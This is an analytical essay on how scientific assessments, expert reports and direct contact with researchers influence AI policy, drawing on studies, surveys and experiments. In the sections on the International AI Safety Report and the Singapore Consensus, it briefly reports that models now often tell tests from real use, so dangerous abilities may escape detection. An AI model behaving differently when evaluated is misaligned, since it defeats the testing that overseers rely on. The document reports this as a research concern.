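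In the debate about relationships between people and AI, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, though the sample was too small to be sure that this was unusual. Only 26% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments contradicted each other, compared with 82% in the debate about extinction. Both sides could have been right in the other pairs, so people in this debate often were talking past each other.

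On extinction and jobs, the study finds that people disagree mostly about what AI will do ($p$ in the worked example), which research could in principle resolve in part. It gives little support to misunderstanding or conflicting values as the main explanation. An important limitation is that Koçak and colleagues analyse only the reasons people give, and few podcast guests will say they oppose a rule because it would cost them money. People's interests might also influence which forecasts they find convincing. And two people who both want to avoid extinction may still disagree about how much growth to give up to make it slightly less likely.

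Interests and values are easier to see in legislatures. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators, about 2% of those they invited. The two parties largely agreed that there was a problem. Among all respondents, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed about what to do and which uses were dangerous.

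| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer formal regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

Republicans also gave more weight to private companies' views and were 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support expanding the government's expertise in AI. The shortage of technical staff may therefore be partly a political choice, and a legislator who opposes bigger government won't necessarily change their mind after learning how little Congress knows about AI.

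These figures are rough, since only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, and the answers came before ChatGPT made AI a prominent political issue. The laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied show the same pattern. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial. It required proof that the software was free from bias, which caused a dispute over whether racial bias was a real problem. The bill passed unanimously after its sponsors dropped that requirement but kept a duty to let the public inspect how the software worked. The bail insurance industry had helped write it. Insurers lose business if courts release more people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want the software regulated.

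In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations had opposed it or asked for radical changes, and no academics testified. The next year, six academics backed a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools, and it won more Republican support. The academics may have persuaded people, but the comparison can't show how much they mattered, because the second bill mostly limited the government, not private companies, and the industry lobbied only weakly against it.

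According to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), members of both parties were alarmed about AI at a House subcommittee meeting in April 2026, and one Republican asked whether humanity might be "engineering our own destruction". But members sometimes had opposite worries. John McGuire, a Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from killing because it had judged killing immoral. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, was worried about the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. A clearer explanation of how the models work probably wouldn't reduce their disagreement.

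## Do scientific assessments and consensus statements shape policy?

Science can settle some of the facts that legislators argue about, but not what their goals should be. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) divides this work into three tasks. Researchers generate evidence, for example by testing whether a chatbot helps people plan a cyberattack. They synthesise it by collecting and weighing many such tests. They form a consensus by working out what experts in the field can agree the evidence shows.

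Doing one of these tasks well doesn't guarantee success at the others. NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 papers in 2025, yet there is still very little evidence on what people use AI models for. A good synthesis may conclude that experts disagree, and even a real consensus on the facts doesn't determine which policy to choose.

### The climate model

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988, is the usual model for turning science into advice that governments accept. Bommasani explains that governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from the nominees for their expertise, while balancing regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors work in three groups, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways of limiting it. They have to respond to tens of thousands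 of comments from experts and governments over two rounds of review (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022, *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*).

Scientists writing a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) discuss a point until they agree, or else describe the disagreement, without taking a vote. They use fixed terms for uncertainty, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They can ask for different wording, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the evidence. Once governments have approved the summary, they find it hard to dispute the science in climate negotiations.

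Seeking consensus can lead an assessment to understate extreme risks. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that IPCC authors favour expected outcomes, on which they can agree, over extreme ones. Suppose eight of ten experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and the other two put it at 30%. All ten can sign a statement that the chance is at least 1%, but their average estimate is nearly 7%. This would be a bigger problem for AI than for climate, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

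AI also changes too quickly for the IPCC's timetable. A full IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. But authors who publish every year have less time to check their drafts.

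Access to data is another difference. Anyone with a good thermometer can record the temperature, but AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. They also employ many of the leading AI researchers, whereas most climate scientists don't work for the oil companies that have a large stake in climate policy.

The IPCC advises a treaty process. Its assessments informed the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, while AI has no comparable global treaty.

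### Three assessments of AI

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Singapore, 2025 |
| Who writes it | More than 30 writers under Yoshua Bengio | 40 scientists and other experts | More than 100 contributors from companies, state institutes, universities and civil society |
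| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Priorities for technical safety research |
| Latest edition | February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Position on policy | Makes no recommendations | "Non-prescriptive" | "Not a policy document" |

In 2003, David Cash and colleagues, who studied how science informs environmental decisions, argued that scientific advice is more likely to influence people who find it relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible and fairly produced. Improving one quality can harm another. For example, inviting every interested group to comment makes the process fairer, but the advice may then arrive too late to be relevant.

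#### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and his team published an interim version of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* summarizes their procedures, under which they should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. Between editions, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) updated the report with a short paper on capabilities in October, and Bengio and colleagues added one on safeguards in November.

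Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sent early drafts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second full edition, to specialists, then sent a complete draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and experts nominated by governments. The writers decided which comments to accept, so governments couldn't rewrite the summary line by line. Governments also haven't endorsed the findings.

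The International AI Safety Report is relevant to any law that relies on testing AI models. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now often distinguish between a test and real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. They make no recommendations, so officials still have to decide how to respond. They also dropped bias, privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition, which makes it less useful to someone regulating hiring software.

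The writers are more credible as a group because they include both Bommasani and Casper, who disagreed about how much evidence lawmakers should wait for. A weakness is that some of the evidence comes from AI companies themselves, such as the security analyses cited to show that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks. The procedures also let the writers use papers without peer review if they judge the quality to be high enough. They could hardly keep up with new research otherwise, but readers have to trust their judgement.

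The process looks fair to most countries. The report lists China, India, Kenya and Nigeria among the countries that nominated experts, but not the United States, whose companies build many of the best models. Its absence makes the findings easier for the US government to ignore, though no less accurate.

#### The UN panel

The UN panel draws on a wider range of countries and disciplines. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

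The General Assembly created the panel by consensus, according to the United Nations, but the US and Ukraine objected to the selection of members. The UN chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported. The US government complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them, and said it would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Two Americans are on the panel, but they don't represent their government. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* mentions a narrower complaint from Ukraine, about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

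The panel's preliminary report covers subjects that Bengio's team left out, such as education, farming and the environment. It finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that the effectiveness of the dozens of governance instruments already in use is rarely measured. A government could use the first finding to argue for hiring its own testers. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's work. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

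In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) question the panel's credibility. The panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't give the amounts or conditions. It hasn't published its members' interests, although the General Assembly required candidates to disclose them during nomination. The European Medicines Agency lets the public search such declarations. The IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them, so Tucker and colleagues are asking for more public disclosure of interests than the IPCC provides.

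Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of smoothing over disagreement. They misquote it slightly, since the panel wrote that no member "is expected to endorse" every point, which is weaker than saying that no member does. Their complaint is still reasonable, because the panel's task includes documenting disagreement, and policymakers can't tell from a statement of "broad consensus" which findings some of the 40 members doubted. They also point out that the panel relies heavily on developers' evidence, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel may have no alternative, but it could explain how it allows for the bias.

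#### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore brought researchers together in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on what AI safety research should study. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as the British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes.

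Fierce rivals can agree on these priorities because Bengio and colleagues chose research that helps all the companies without much weakening their competitive positions. One priority is to develop tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. The 2025 edition covered three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had occurred despite preventive measures. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

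This is a different kind of consensus from the IPCC's. Experts can agree that the world needs better tests of models' hacking ability without agreeing on how dangerous current models are. The document is therefore more useful to research funders than to legislators, although the new edition includes a note that sorts the priorities by policy area, such as child safety. Company participation makes the list more realistic about how developers work, but companies may also prefer priorities that place no obligations on them. Bengio and colleagues warn that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

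#### The same people

The three assessments are less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the international report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee in Singapore. Casper wrote for the international report and was a lead writer in Singapore. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are members of the UN panel and senior advisers to the international report. This overlap helps explain why both reports call the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence an "evidence dilemma". A minister who finds the same warning in all three assessments shouldn't count it as three independent confirmations.

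### What can citations show?

It is hard to show that any of the three has changed a law. The UN panel presented its findings to governments in Geneva in July 2026, as IISD reported, too recently for much legislation to have followed. The international report has had more time, but the General Assembly's resolution creating the UN panel, which came seven months after the report's first full edition, cites only earlier UN resolutions. Ideas can also spread through people without being cited. Bengio, for example, was one of the chairs who drafted the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models.

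Bengio and colleagues note that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that a few jurisdictions are starting to require some of these practices. Both changes fit their report's message, but companies and governments had other reasons for them, including earlier promises at AI summits.

Researchers sometimes measure influence with Overton, a database that records which scientific papers and other policy documents a policy document cites. Bornmann and colleagues used it to study 10,846 documents on climate change. The number of documents peaked around the Copenhagen summit of 2009 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. The papers they cited were on average 5.8 years old. The number of times policy documents cited a paper correlated only weakly (0.20) with the number of times scientists cited it. Such a database can show which research reaches policy organisations, how quickly,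 and whether it is the research scientists use most.

Citation analysis can't show what changed a decision. Bornmann and colleagues explain that documents tend to contain fewer citations the closer they are to a decision. Policy briefs often leave them out, and legal texts usually have none.

Overton also defines policy documents very broadly. It includes the IPCC's reports, which cited 54,251 papers, more than any other source in the study. A climate scientist can therefore gain a policy citation because other scientists cited their work. The Heartland Institute, an American think tank that critics accuse of spreading climate misinformation, was another large source, citing 12,914 papers. Someone may cite a paper because it changed their mind, or because it supports what they had already decided.

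The database is much larger now but has similar gaps. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million documents and found references to research in only 7.7% of them.

| Publisher of the document | Share citing at least one scholarly work |
|---|---|
| Governments | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 31.0% |

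Governments may use less research than think tanks do, or they may use it without citing it. About 67% of the documents in the database were in English and 40% came from the United States, so it is a poor guide to influence in countries such as Kenya or Japan.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the AI assessments, and it would be harder to do than for climate. Overton finds papers by searching Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, so it may miss AI research that exists only as a preprint. It might also treat the 2025 International AI Safety Report as a policy document, because the British government published it.

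Bornmann and colleagues suggest following the chain from a scientific assessment to a policy brief, a government report and finally a law. California has a short chain of this kind.

### From an expert report to a law in California

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June. Two of its lead writers, Bommasani and Singer, have also written for the International AI Safety Report, which the California report cites. In July, Senator Wiener expanded his new bill, SB 53, and his office said he based the changes on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it in September, and the opening section of the law mentions the group.

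| Part of SB 53 | The experts' report | Other origins |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish a safety framework | Recommends more openness about safety practices | SB 1047, companies' own frameworks |
| Developers report serious incidents | Recommends a reporting system | SB 1047 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Recommends it | SB 1047, and SB 53 itself before the experts' draft |
| Threshold of $10^{26}$ operations | Warns against using compute alone | President Biden's 2023 order, SB 1047 |
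| Plan for a public computing cluster | Not a recommendation | SB 1047 |

SB 1047 already contained a version of every part in the table. Wiener had also announced the whistleblower protections and the computing cluster in February 2025, before the experts published anything. The July changes, which added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, are better evidence of influence. But Wiener had good reason to credit the report whatever he thought of it, because the governor who commissioned it could veto his bill.

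California's report probably did more to make old ideas acceptable than to supply new ones. It doesn't account for everything Wiener left out of SB 53, which has no compulsory audit even though the experts favoured independent assessment. New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2025 without a comparable expert report, which suggests that legislators might have adopted such rules anyway. The report may still have been decisive for California's governor.

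By Cash's criteria, its main advantage was relevance. The person who would decide whether to sign the bill had asked for it, and it arrived while legislators were still working on the text. The international assessments are written for everyone, so they seldom reach a particular decision-maker just when they are needed.

### Should NeurIPS try to form a consensus?

Bommasani argues that NeurIPS should try to form a consensus. More than 16,000 people attended it in person in 2024, and no other AI conference matches its reputation. He wants the International AI Safety Report to stick to synthesis, which already takes more than 100 people many months. He considers the AI summits too political. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at one in 2023 about the "full spectrum of AI risk", and her successor, J. D. Vance, said at another in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

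He suggests starting with cheap experiments: a standing working group, a special category for papers, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. These would first address questions that depend on technical expertise. For example, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but experts haven't agreed which methods those are. A list of tests that most experts considered valid, with the cost of running each one, would help regulators even without advice on how strict to be.

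He wrote the paper before the UN panel existed and called the lack of a consensus process a "complete void". The panel now fills part of that void. He also warns that competing efforts to build consensus can fragment it.

One objection is that politics isn't NeurIPS's business. Bommasani replies that the conference already publishes work on policy and that its reviewers already influence what the field treats as established.

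Another objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others think it will be important but quite ordinary. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC, and that people can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty without agreeing on the answer. The 2025 international report found high-level agreement, for example, on judging openly released models by their marginal risk. This argument is persuasive for questions of measurement, but it is less help to a government deciding whether to restrict an openly released model, because experts still disagree about how large the marginal risk is.

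The objection about industry is harder to answer. Many company staff attend NeurIPS and some help lead it, and the conference depends heavily on the industry's money. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage the problem much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can step aside because plenty of others can review the paper. Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for companies that would have to run the tests. The group would lose much of its expertise if they all stepped aside, but letting them stay would give the companies a say in their own obligations.

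NeurIPS could at least publish the survey results for company employees and independent researchers separately. If 70% of company employees and 40% of independent researchers thought a test was too expensive to require, a policymaker would learn more from those two figures than from a combined 55%.

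## Does direct contact with researchers change what policymakers do?

A researcher who meets a legislator might be able to answer the question that legislator has this week, which an assessment written for every government can't do. One experiment has tested this kind of contact on AI, and others have tested it in child policy, public health and veterans' affairs. Their results are hard to compare because they measured very different things, from clicks on a link to public support for a bill.

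### Three ways to use research

Scholars usually sort these outcomes into three types, which they trace to Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how officials used social science in the 1970s. Officials make *instrumental* use of research when it directly informs a decision, *conceptual* use when it changes how they think about a problem, and *symbolic* use, which some researchers call tactical, when they cite it to defend a position they already held.

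Suppose a legislator reads that paraphrasing removes most watermarks from AI text. If she deletes a clause in a bill that relies on such watermarks, her use of the research is instrumental. If she starts asking who spreads fake content instead of how to detect it, the use is conceptual. If she had always opposed the bill and quotes the study in a speech, the use is symbolic. Someone who hears only the speech can't tell which kind of use has occurred. All three require her to pay attention to the research, but she may pay attention without using it.

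### An email experiment on AI

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, an experiment they report in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. Each office received one of six versions. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Others offered neutral information with a fact sheet, or told a story, such as Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition. Half the versions stressed ethics and half stressed economic competition. All invited the office to a webinar on AI for state legislators.

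Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, although their summary for general readers gives 30% for stories. Expert information and stories did about equally well, and so did ethics and economics.

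These are relative increases, so their importance depends on what share of control offices responded. If 5% did, a 28% increase would bring the rate to 6.4%, or 34 more offices, with about 2,400 in each group. If 20% did, the same percentage increase would mean about 136 more.

Part of the increase may also have come from the links. People have more reason to click on a story about a wrongful arrest than on the home page of an organisation they have never heard of, whether or not they want to learn about AI policy.

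The experiment measured attention, which all three kinds of use require but which doesn't guarantee any of them, let alone a change in policy. The person who clicked may have been an assistant who never told the legislator. A legislator who attended the webinar may have forgotten it, agreed with it and done nothing, or sponsored a bill that died in committee.

The date also matters, because offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond, which suggests that novelty helped. AI is much less novel to legislators now that they face hundreds of bills on it. Jacobson and colleagues also note that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan, and that later events have made this less certain. As a result, legislators in 2026 might see an email as lobbying when they would have seen it as neutral help in 2021.

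### Matching researchers with congressional offices

The next three experiments were not about AI. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 test of a more demanding kind of contact in child and family policy. The team randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers to treatment or control groups.

Programme staff first asked each treated office what it was working on and what evidence it needed. The programme then found researchers who knew the subject, trained them in how Congress works and arranged meetings. The researchers could write briefs, give testimony or comment on draft bills, but could not lobby. Control offices received research materials that were already public.

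Crowley and colleagues found that, over the next six months, 23.3% more treated offices than control offices introduced a child or family bill that referred to research evidence. The treated offices were no more likely to introduce child and family bills in general.

Crowley and colleagues give no margin of error for the 23.3%, and don't say whether it means percentage points. Across both groups, 65% of offices introduced a bill with research language. Assuming two groups of equal size, the two readings look like this:

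| Meaning of 23.3% | Treated offices | Control offices | Rough 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 77% | 54% | 4 to 42 points |
| Relative increase | 72% | 58% | −6 to 33 points |

Crowley and Scott call the difference statistically significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article for a wider audience in Issues in Science and Technology. That fits the first reading better, but the true effect could still be anything from very small to very large.

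The trial doesn't show whether better laws followed, because Crowley and colleagues did not measure whether the bills passed or how good they were. Their coders counted several kinds of research language, including calls for new studies, so even a poor bill could count if it called for a study. Crowley and Scott point to a review of federal bills on behavioural health, in which those that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. But a sponsor who is serious about a bill will probably both look up the research and work harder to get the bill passed.

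The trial also included a survey of congressional staff. After the programme, those in treated offices valued conceptual use of research 7% more than those in control offices, with no clear difference for instrumental or symbolic use. This is weak evidence, because three independent tests have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck alone, and staff who had just received free help may have felt kindly towards researchers when they answered.

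The programme had a clearer effect on researchers' contact with policymakers. Researchers in the control group, who got ordinary training materials, had less contact as the trial went on, while those in the programme roughly kept theirs up. This took a good deal of work. In an earlier pilot, about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours responding to requests from ten offices, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites an independent ethnography in which offices found the help useful. That is reassuring, since the team running the trial had developed the programme itself, but a trial by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

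### Emails about COVID-19

The same research centre tried a cheaper method during the pandemic, described in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023). It assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive research summaries by email and 1,016 to receive nothing. Legislators in the first group and their staff got up to 75 emails over about a year. Each email came from a named researcher, linked to a one- or two-page fact sheet and offered to answer questions. On average, each mailing led to two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting.

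Scott and colleagues then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 phrases associated with research, such as "data shows". Treated legislators wrote 24% more posts containing these phrases (95% confidence interval: 4% to 48%). That is about 790 extra posts, or roughly one for every four treated legislators over 16 months. About 70% of all legislators in the sample wrote no posts containing these phrases.

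Nobody checked whether the posts were accurate, so "Data shows that masks don't work" would have counted the same as a correct summary of the evidence. The posts also can't show whether a legislator had learned something or was looking for support, because a legislator may well write the same sentence in either case.

In contrast to the other results, treated legislators wrote fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge, such as calls for studies. The abstract reports a 31% reduction, but the detailed results show a rate 0.31 times that of the control group, which is a 69% reduction. Scott and colleagues suggest that the legislators may have felt they already had enough research. If so, contact with researchers may fail to win the support for research that some people hope for.

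### Briefings on veterans' bills

The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring decisions. In 2015, as a doctoral student, he worked unpaid for a veterans' caucus, an informal group of legislators in a southern state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each of about 75 legislators, who got a short research report and about 15 minutes of discussion. For every 20 legislators he spoke to, about one more cosponsored a bill, publicly putting their name to it. Zelizer described the experiment on the podcast of the Niskanen Center, an American think tank.

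He repeated the experiment in 2016 and also tested whether briefings affected colleagues. The legislators shared offices, and their assistants sat together and talked all day. A briefing affected a legislator's unbriefed office-mate about 60% as much as it affected the legislator who received it.

Cosponsoring is a decision, so this experiment came closest to measuring instrumental use. But cosponsoring requires little of a legislator, and Zelizer was working for a group with an interest in the subject, so some legislators may have responded to the caucus's apparent approval rather than to the information.

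His favourite example shows how little information can do when the obstacle is something else. Students training to be military officers had to take extra classes, which used up their state scholarships a semester or two early. A bill that would have fixed this was pro-military, pro-student and easy to understand, but it failed because the state didn't want to pay for it.

Another guest on the podcast, Christian Fong, found that this kind of influence also exists in Congress. When a member joined a committee mid-term, colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. A researcher with little time might therefore do the most good by briefing a legislator whom others already consult, such as Jay Obernolte on AI. But if that legislator misunderstood something, the misunderstanding could spread in the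 same way.

| Experiment | Contact | What it counted | Use it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff, AI | One email and an invitation | Clicks, registrations, attendance | None, only attention |
| Crowley and colleagues, child and family policy | Meetings with matched researchers | Research language in bills, staff attitudes | Perhaps conceptual |
| Scott and colleagues, COVID-19 | Up to 75 emails | Research language in posts | Unclear |
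| Zelizer, veterans | A report and a short talk | Cosponsorship | Closest to instrumental |

The experiment with the most convincing outcome dealt with the least controversial subject. Zelizer expects smaller spillovers on contested issues, where legislators already know more. Frontier AI is now contested, with companies lobbying on one side and campaigners on the other. But many AI bills concern routine matters, such as what a government department must record when it buys software, and his results may apply to those.

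### Fellowships and staff training

A fellowship offers far more contact than a 15-minute briefing. TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts on emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. Other programmes teach people who already work there. Transformer reported that the Foundation for American Innovation runs an AI policy fellowship for conservative staff and co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers, with dinners, talks and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford University holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff.

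Fellowships are likely to work better than emails because a fellow is in the room when staff draft a bill and can point out that nobody knows how to measure what a clause requires. The fellow also learns why the office can't simply take the advice. The main limit is scale. Crowley and Scott point out that full-time fellowships take only a handful of scientists a year.

Controlled evidence on AI fellowships is hard to find, and none of the four experiments tested one. The number of people a programme has placed is no substitute, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the programme.

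Comparing offices that host fellows with those that don't would also be misleading. If 30 host offices introduced two AI bills each while other offices averaged half a bill, the fellows might not be the cause. The hosts probably asked for a fellow because they already planned to work on AI, so they might have introduced the same bills anyway. Fellows also select themselves, since a computer scientist who gives up a year's industry salary to work in Congress may have been heading for a policy career even without the programme.

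The other concern is who funds the fellowships. Transformer reports criticism that they too often have links to the technology industry. Philanthropic funding, such as Coefficient Giving's early support for Horizon, raises a similar question. A funder can influence the advice an office receives without telling fellows what to say, by favouring programmes that choose people who worry about the same risks. An office with no other technical staff has nobody to offer a second opinion. A trip to hear from AI companies can sway policymakers in the opposite direction, even if everything they hear is true.

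Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do good on the whole, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it could hire its own experts. Fellows whom Congress doesn't have to pay might even delay that hiring by making the shortage easier to live with. Reviving something like the Office of Technology Assessment would cost close to $100 million a year, according to one estimate quoted in Transformer. Few politicians want to ask voters for more congressional staff.

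### Is it enough to translate research?

*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) argues that working across research and policy depends on building relationships and dealing with the unequal standing of academics, officials and practitioners. It objects to the common advice that researchers "translate" their findings for policymakers, which usually means writing shorter papers in plainer words, because simpler communication isn't enough.

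They make the case with two examples. The US AI Safety Institute Consortium brought together companies, universities and campaign groups to help a federal standards agency develop guidance on AI. The Public Technology Leadership Collaborative is a smaller network in which researchers and government officials learn from one another. Data & Society, the research institute where three of the four writers work, set up the Collaborative, so they know it from the inside and have a stake in its reputation.

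Two case studies can show how relationships help, but not how much. The experiments give the argument some support. In the trial by Crowley and colleagues, offices matched with researchers did more with research than control offices, which received publicly available research, roughly what translation provides. But the matched researchers also answered the offices' own questions, so a very good memo on the right question might have worked as well without a relationship. The COVID-19 trial is slight evidence against the argument, since emails alone seem to have changed what some legislators wrote, though the emails invited conversation and sometimes led to one.

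Relationships have drawbacks that short papers don't. They give an advantage to researchers who live near the capital, have time to spare and know the right people. An official may also trust a familiar researcher on subjects the researcher knows little about. Relationships that depend on a government body are fragile. The consortium's parent institute, for example, has since been renamed without the word "safety".

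The objection is strongest when a clear summary has already failed. If an official understands a finding but can't use it because the budget is fixed or the minister disagrees, rewriting the summary won't help. A researcher who knows the official might find out what the obstacle is, but might not be able to remove it.

### Public consultations on AI

Researchers without contacts in government can respond to a public consultation. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared how the United States, Colombia and Australia ran consultations on AI.

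| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models whose weights anyone can download | National roadmap for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Time to comment | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Two months in 2023 |
| Submissions | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Share from universities and research bodies | 8% | 58% | 15% of those published |
| What followed | A report that didn't show how comments had affected it | A final version six days later, with the same structure | A response linking concerns to measures |

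The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and didn't attach it to the call for comments. One respondent complained of trouble finding it. Australia made the most effort, adding roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none was responsive. That seems harsh on Australia. By their own account, its government named particular submissions it was responding to and set up a temporary group of experts after people asked for specialist oversight.

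The study also cannot show what the governments would have done without the comments. In July 2024, the American agency recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. Many anonymous commenters had argued for openness, but the agency may have already planned to recommend this. A government can also use an idea from a submission without crediting it. Colombia's ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had included relevant contributions in the final roadmap, but they could not find them in the text.

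The Colombian case is the most useful for researchers. Academics submitted more than half of the comments, with little visible effect, but the ministry had already consulted academics and industry leaders before the public saw a draft. If their views shaped the roadmap, they probably did so then. This would fit Schiff's 2022 dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, which concludes that experts largely drive the American AI agenda and that the public plays little part in shaping policy solutions. Researchers who wait for the public consultation may be too late, and those who get involved earlier have an advantage over most citizens.

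### How to test AI briefings and fellowships

A trial of AI briefings could start with state legislators, who are numerous and write many of the bills. Princeton University already has a suitable setting. *The State AI Policy Forum*, from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a forum that aims to educate legislators without advocacy and invites academics to advise it.

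All the offices in the trial would get the same written briefings. Half of them, chosen at random, would also have a researcher on call for a whole legislative session. Any difference between the groups would then come from the contact. Existing trials leave unsettled whether contact has an effect beyond that of written information.

The outcome should be the quality of the bills and amendments that the offices write. Engineers and lawyers who didn't know which offices had a researcher could grade each text on a few questions:

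- Does the definition cover the systems the sponsor had in mind?
- Could a regulator tell whether a company had complied?
- Does the bill require anything that nobody knows how to do?

These questions do not reward legislators for agreeing with the researchers. Asking legislators for their views at the start would also help distinguish those who changed their minds from those who found new support for a view they already held.

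How many offices would it take? Let $p_1$ be the share of control offices that produce a good text and $p_2$ the share with a researcher on call. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

offices. To detect a rise from 20% to 30%, $n$ is about 290, or 580 offices altogether. To detect a rise to 25%, an effect as large as Zelizer's, the trial would need about 2,180.

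That assumes that offices don't influence one another, which is unlikely. The trial could assign whole states to one group or the other, so that offices in the same building get the same treatment. But offices in one state resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. If 5% of the variation in the outcome is between states, a trial across 50 states can't provide more information than 1,000 independent offices would, however many offices take part. It could still detect a ten-point effect, but not a five-point one.

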